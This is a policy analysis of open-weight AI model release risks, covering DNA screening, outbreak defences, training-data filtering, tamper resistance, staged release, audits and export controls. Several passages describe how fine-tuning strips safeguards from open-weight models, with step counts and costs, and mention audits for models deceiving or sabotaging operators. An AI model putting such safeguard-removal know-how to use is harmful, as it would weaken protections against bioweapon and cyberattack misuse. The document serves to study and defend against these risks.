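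In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, notes that the European Commission included screening in the biotechnology law it proposed in December 2025. The proposal can bind suppliers only once the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it.

American rules could still influence suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to US customers, even without an international agreement. This incentive would be strongest for companies that depend on those customers and would hardly affect a small supplier that sells only in its own country.

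### Defences that work against any outbreak

Other defences can still limit the harm if screening fails or an outbreak has a natural cause. They work whether or not an attacker used AI. IFP warns that the response to a biological attack in the near future would look much like the response to COVID-19, with lockdowns and a long wait for vaccines. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, and calls DNA screening only one of many tools.

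Early detection gives every later measure more time. Doctors normally notice an outbreak when enough patients have unusual symptoms, but laboratories can also look for signs of infection in sewage or in samples from travellers. Tests for known pathogens are cheap, while reading all the genetic material in a sample costs more but could reveal something new. If infections double every five days, finding the outbreak two weeks earlier means finding it when there are about seven times fewer infections:

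2^(14 ÷ 5) ≈ 7

Detection saves lives only if people act on it. Masks and respirators can help immediately if hospitals and other essential workplaces already have them. Reusable respirators suit stockpiles well because each one can replace many disposable masks. People still have to wear them properly, and they don't help much at home, where few people would wear one all day.

Cleaner indoor air protects people without any action on their part. Ventilation, filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light can remove or disable airborne germs, so a building that has them is safer even before anyone knows an outbreak has begun. The equipment can also reduce ordinary infections such as flu, so the money isn't wasted if no attack happens. But installing it in enough schools, offices and hospitals is difficult and could take many years.

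Several partial measures together can have a large effect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and cleaner air and masks each cut transmission by 30%:

2.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 1.2

One case would lead to about 9,500 new cases in the tenth round of infection without these measures, but only about eight with them. Real reductions would vary widely between places, and the outbreak in this example still grows slowly even with the measures. But the delay would give researchers much more time to produce a vaccine.

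Vaccines can give the strongest protection, but they arrive late. CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccine development, set a goal in 2021 of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, about a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccines took. Factories would still have to make billions of doses, and health workers would have to deliver them. Antiviral drugs that work against many related viruses could provide some protection in the meantime, because governments can stockpile them before knowing which virus will appear.

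The design models that create new risks can also speed up this work. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that could capture a pathogen for a test to detect, or attach to a virus as a treatment. Some groups have already made such proteins for influenza and the COVID-19 virus. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that these benefits deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

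| Defence | When it starts to help | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Before anyone is harmed | Attacks that require bought DNA | Suppliers and machines that don't screen |
| Early detection | Days or weeks after the first infections | Most spreading diseases, if the tests are broad enough | Needs a quick response |
| Protective equipment | Immediately, if already in stock | Mainly diseases that spread through air or close contact | People must wear it properly |
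| Clean indoor air | From the first day, once installed | Airborne diseases | Slow to install widely |
| Vaccines | After months | Usually one disease or a few related ones | Slow to develop, make and deliver |

Screening is much cheaper than fighting an epidemic and can prevent all the harm from an attack, but it can't stop natural outbreaks or attackers who don't need to buy DNA. The other defences cover more causes, but all except clean air depend on people acting in time, after some have already fallen ill. They also offer little protection against most toxins, which don't spread from person to person. For the kind of threat in the Microsoft-led study, stopping the DNA order is therefore far more useful than preparing for an outbreak.

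## Deciding what to add to the stock

DNA screening and software fixes have to protect against misuse of whatever models are in circulation, so each more capable release can make that harder. Developers and governments can still influence which models are released next. A developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them, so it needs a stricter rule for publishing weights than for launching a closed model.

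An example with invented numbers shows why. A developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its new model is safe, in which case launching it brings 100 units of benefit. There is a 10% chance that the tests missed a serious danger, and publishing the weights would then do 500 units of net harm. If the developer publishes now, the expected result is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Suppose the developer instead spends six months on further tests with a small group of users. This delay costs 10 units of benefit but reveals the danger if there is one, so the developer publishes only a safe model:

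0.9 × 90 = 81

Now suppose the developer plans to keep the weights private. It can withdraw the model when trouble appears, after only 50 units of harm:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85

Launching the closed model immediately is slightly better than waiting. With the open-weight model, waiting is about twice as good as launching immediately, because the developer can't stop the harm once it has started.

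Waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to run extra tests. If those tests had a 50% chance of revealing the danger, the result would be 56, still better than publishing now. If they revealed nothing, it would be 31, which is worse.

Defenders can also use the time before a release to fix vulnerable software. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after adaptation, and how much harm society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release in January but acceptable in July, if defenders have fixed enough software by then. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection after release.

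The usual objection is that a rival will publish a similar model anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) acknowledges that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous. But if the rival's model is a close substitute, it also provides most of the benefits. Suppose it reduces both the benefit and the harm of the developer's own release by 90%. Publishing now is then worth 4 units and waiting is worth 8.1, so waiting is still better, but by a much smaller margin. The objection is strongest when the rival's model would serve attackers just as well but lawful users much less well, for example because it handles their language badly.

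### Filtering the training data

Most safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can try to keep a model from learning it in the first place by removing dangerous material from the training data. In the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same general collection of text with different amounts of biology removed.

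Their filter looked for terms common in papers on potentially dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". Most documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strictest version removed all the others, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and put many harmless ones back, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

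To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Many questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version that didn't let the models compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

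The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which typically fail within several hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards in the other models.

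This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Someone who can afford that can probably afford to continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle may be smaller for an attacker who can use an unfiltered model to write some of the missing material.

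Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts could answer easily if they had the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models also did well once they had the summary. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a model that can quickly read and combine many papers might save an attacker a lot of work.

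OpenAI also filtered some biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that its researchers found the filter ineffective. Developers publish too little about their filters to show why. One likely reason is that OpenAI let the adapted model search the web during its biology tests, where it could have found what the filter had removed. The model is also about 17 times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filtering. In worst-case tests, gpt-oss still stayed below OpenAI's danger threshold, but this doesn't show that the filter was the reason.

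Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, argues that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular experimental results, which a model has to have read. It also warns that a strong model might work out some of what is missing. Hacking relies more on general programming skill, and removing that skill could make a model worse at ordinary work. Filtering also seems to do little about behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as producing abusive text.

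### Making models harder to retrain

Developers can also try to build tamper resistance into a model after its main training. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it stopped models from using the summaries they were given, which filtering could not do. But when the researchers both trained the models further and gave them the summaries, they defeated every defence they had tried, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking.

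Results from 2026 show little progress on methods of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best ones withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training when outside teams test them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which as few as ten unrelated training examples broke leading methods for removing knowledge from a model. According to Casper and colleagues, longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

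The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also warrants some caution, because the people who built the filtered models chose the attacks. They acknowledge that other attacks would probably work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more generally that it is still hard to measure how robust such safeguards are.

Skilled people share the models they alter, so a safeguard keeps protecting against novices only if it defeats everyone willing to publish a version without it. Until someone publishes one, even a modest safeguard could delay novices.

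A newer approach is to store a dangerous ability in a separate part of the model, which the developer removes before publishing the rest. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have worked on training methods for this. If it works, a developer could keep the full model for vetted users and publish the safer part, without training two models from scratch. So far, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

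### Releasing in stages

A developer that widens access gradually can learn more about a model before publishing its weights. Thinking Machines proposes letting defenders use the model first so they can find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then train it further on the developer's servers, and vetted safety researchers can examine its weights. The public gets a monitored service before anyone can download the model. The developer should move to the next stage only if the evidence supports it, and may decide never to publish the weights.

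Hosted fine-tuning is particularly informative because users can change the model while the developer can still see what they do and close their accounts. It is closer to the conditions after release than an ordinary chat service is. It also gives legitimate users much of what they want from open weights, though it does not let them keep private data on their own machines.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then widened access and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. The staged release may have given defenders useful warning, but the model's safeguards still proved easy to get around, and attackers later used it in the South Korean break-ins.

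The stages can also be too short to achieve much. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 only 11 days after launching the model. Most organisations would still have been exposed, because they typically take longer than that to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Seeing no misuse during a monitored trial is only weak evidence that a model is safe. People who plan to misuse it have good reason to wait until the weights are released, because nobody can monitor their use after that. Suppose 20 groups want to misuse a model and each has a 10% chance of trying the monitored version first. The developer would expect to see only two of them. It should therefore use the trial mainly to find out what the model can do and to give defenders a head start.

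Some technical methods give users more access than a service does but less than a full release. A developer can keep part of the model on its own server while the rest runs on the user's machine, but this slows the model down, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing part. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without being able to read its weights. Casper and colleagues report that current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

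### Audits with access to the weights

Outsiders can also do worst-case testing, called a full-access audit, if the developer gives them the weights before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) lists training-data filtering and full-access audits among the most important measures. The ranking is the best guess of the institute's researchers, and because the institute helped run *Deep Ignorance*, the ranking isn't independent support for filtering.

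Full-access audits are still rare, and even the British and American government testers had only a hosted version of Kimi K3 before its release. Thinking Machines did more with Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. They looked for dangerous biological and hacking abilities, harm to vulnerable users, and signs that the models might deceive or sabotage their operators. The company also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and found them no more dangerous in biology or hacking than existing open-weight models.

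This is good practice, especially for models that Thinking Machines says are not among the most capable. But the company did the hostile training itself, and an outside team might have found something it missed. It also judged the models against others already in circulation, and each release in a series can pass that test while the total risk keeps rising. The company promises a more detailed framework for deciding when to stop a release.

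An audit also needs a date and a description of what the testers examined. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer changes the training data, the later training, the model's tools or how the model is released. Otherwise a company could get approval for an early version and then release a more capable one.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Who should decide on releases became a public dispute in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, more than 200 companies and other organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face, signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

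The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue against "premature restrictions", which could reduce competition or drive development abroad. They ask for protections based on demonstrated harms. The signatories have commercial reasons to support open weights, since many sell chips, rent out computing power or build products on other companies' models.

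Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect US AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals. He asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities, would be exempt. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells access to closed models.

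Neither side wants a general ban. They disagree mainly about what evidence should come before a release. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a product that a company can recall, but by the time a model with open weights has caused demonstrated harm, it may be too late to do anything about it. A testing rule can also go wrong, for example if it is so slow or expensive that only the largest companies can publish anything.

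The letter's strongest argument is that open release helps defenders. A security team can run an open-weight model on confidential code and train it for its own systems. Thinking Machines cites the winners of a US government competition to find and fix software flaws, who had fine-tuned a model for the job. Open weights also help defenders who can't get vetted access to a closed model.

Amodei doubts that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives biology as the clearest exception, because defences against a new virus take a long time to develop and distribute. The case for open release is therefore better in cybersecurity than in biology, though it is weakest for organisations that can't install fixes quickly and for defenders who already have a stronger closed model.

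Amodei writes that the tests he proposes would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. A purely American rule would cover American releases, but people could still download untested models from other countries.

### China's export controls

Chinese developers publish many of the most capable open-weight models, so the Chinese government has a large influence on what enters circulation. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe several reasons for the government's support of these releases. China has much less computing power than the United States, and open models let developers around the world improve Chinese technology. The models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design for, and government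 and military users can run them offline without depending on a foreign company.

Chinese scholars have proposed treating models differently according to how sensitive they are. In May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing suggested three tiers at a meeting organised by China's highest court. Developers would only have to register basic technology. Advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, while technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Chinese state media later explained similar ideas to a general audience, but the tiers were still only a proposal.

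Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop open-weight releases and has evidently not considered the risks unacceptable so far. Because the best US models are about six months ahead, officials may also expect the United States to discover new dangers first, which would give them time to block a similar Chinese release. Webster thinks a major cyberattack or a demonstration that AI can help create a pathogen could change their minds, though they might respond with stricter training rules instead of a ban.

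On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would also prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws.

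The draft is much less strict about open weights in general. According to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a ministry spokesperson said that developers who want to open-source AI technology would get automatic licences almost as soon as they report the export. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Access through an app or an API would also be exempt, even if the model behind it is restricted, because the technology stays in China.

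These rules would therefore give officials a record of some releases without blocking most of them. Their effect depends heavily on how officials interpret the ban on malicious-code technology. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can write both exploits and ordinary software. Applying the ban to such models could stop many of the releases that matter most for hacking, while applying it only to specialised tools would have little effect on the models in circulation.

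The draft does not appear to have been finalized by early December. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that public comments were due by 15 November and that exporters already had to register certain transfers from 16 October. The final version could still treat open weights differently.

### What US export law can reach

American export controls can affect a model before its developer publishes it, but they have little effect afterwards. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. It exempted models whose weights were already public. The government withdrew the rule two days before the compliance deadline, and Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it.

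A closed model is easier to control. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department had withdrawn its order by early July, according to a Shenzhen government bulletin (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*).

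The same order would have achieved almost nothing if Anthropic had already published the weights. The episode also shows an advantage of open weights for lawful users, because a government order can suddenly cut off their access to a closed model.

Tighter export controls on chips could delay a Chinese developer's next open-weight model, but they wouldn't take away the models people already have. Amodei supports limiting access to chips, along with action against companies that copy closed models by training on their answers at industrial scale.

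### A checklist for a permanent release

A developer should answer the following questions before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. Smaller models that are clearly weaker than existing ones need a much shorter check.

| Question | Who should answer it | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do after a capable attacker has adapted it? | Outside auditors who have the weights | The result passes a limit set before the test |
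| Which safeguards would survive further training? | The same auditors | The case for release depends on safeguards that users can remove |
| What would people lose if the release came six months later? | The developer and likely users | A hosted version would provide most of the benefit |
| Could attackers get the same help elsewhere? | Independent testers | The only good substitutes are closed models with working safeguards |
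| Are the likely targets ready? | Security and health agencies | Defenders need more time and are using it well |
| How much risk have all releases added since a fixed date? | A government body | This model would take the total over the limit |
| Who will respond if someone finds a new danger? | The developer, model libraries and hosting companies | Nobody has agreed to do it |
| Who will pay for the defences that the release makes necessary? | The developer and the government | Nobody has set aside the money |

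A single developer can't easily answer the question about total risk, because it depends on everyone's releases. Suppose a government decides that open-weight models may raise the expected harm from cyberattacks by at most 20% after January 2026. Earlier releases have already raised it by 17%, and a new model would add 4%:

1.17 × 1.04 ≈ 1.22

The new model would push the total risk over the limit, although it appears to add little risk itself. Such a limit could encourage developers to release models quickly, before others use it up. The government could reduce this incentive by reviewing models in groups and approving those that offer the most benefit for the risk they add. It should also reconsider the limit when defences improve, because a release that was too dangerous at first may become acceptable.

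The question of payment matters because the developer gets much of the credit for a release while other people bear much of the burden. Volunteers may have to fix software flaws that the model helps people find, and hospitals may have to replace equipment sooner. Tse and colleagues note that it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

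The developer could reasonably pay some of these costs in advance. If a model helped people find 2,000 additional serious flaws in open-source software, and each took 20 hours to fix at $100 an hour, the work would cost $4 million, a small part of what it costs to develop a leading model. The developer should set the money aside before release, since it may have less reason to pay later or may no longer exist. American coal companies have to provide a similar guarantee before surface mining, so that there is money to restore the land if they go bankrupt.

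No developer could cover the cost of a major epidemic in this way. Governments would have to pay for most of the response, and much of the loss would fall on people who never used the model. So governments have good reason to require an independent audit before release, at least for models that might substantially help someone cause an epidemic.
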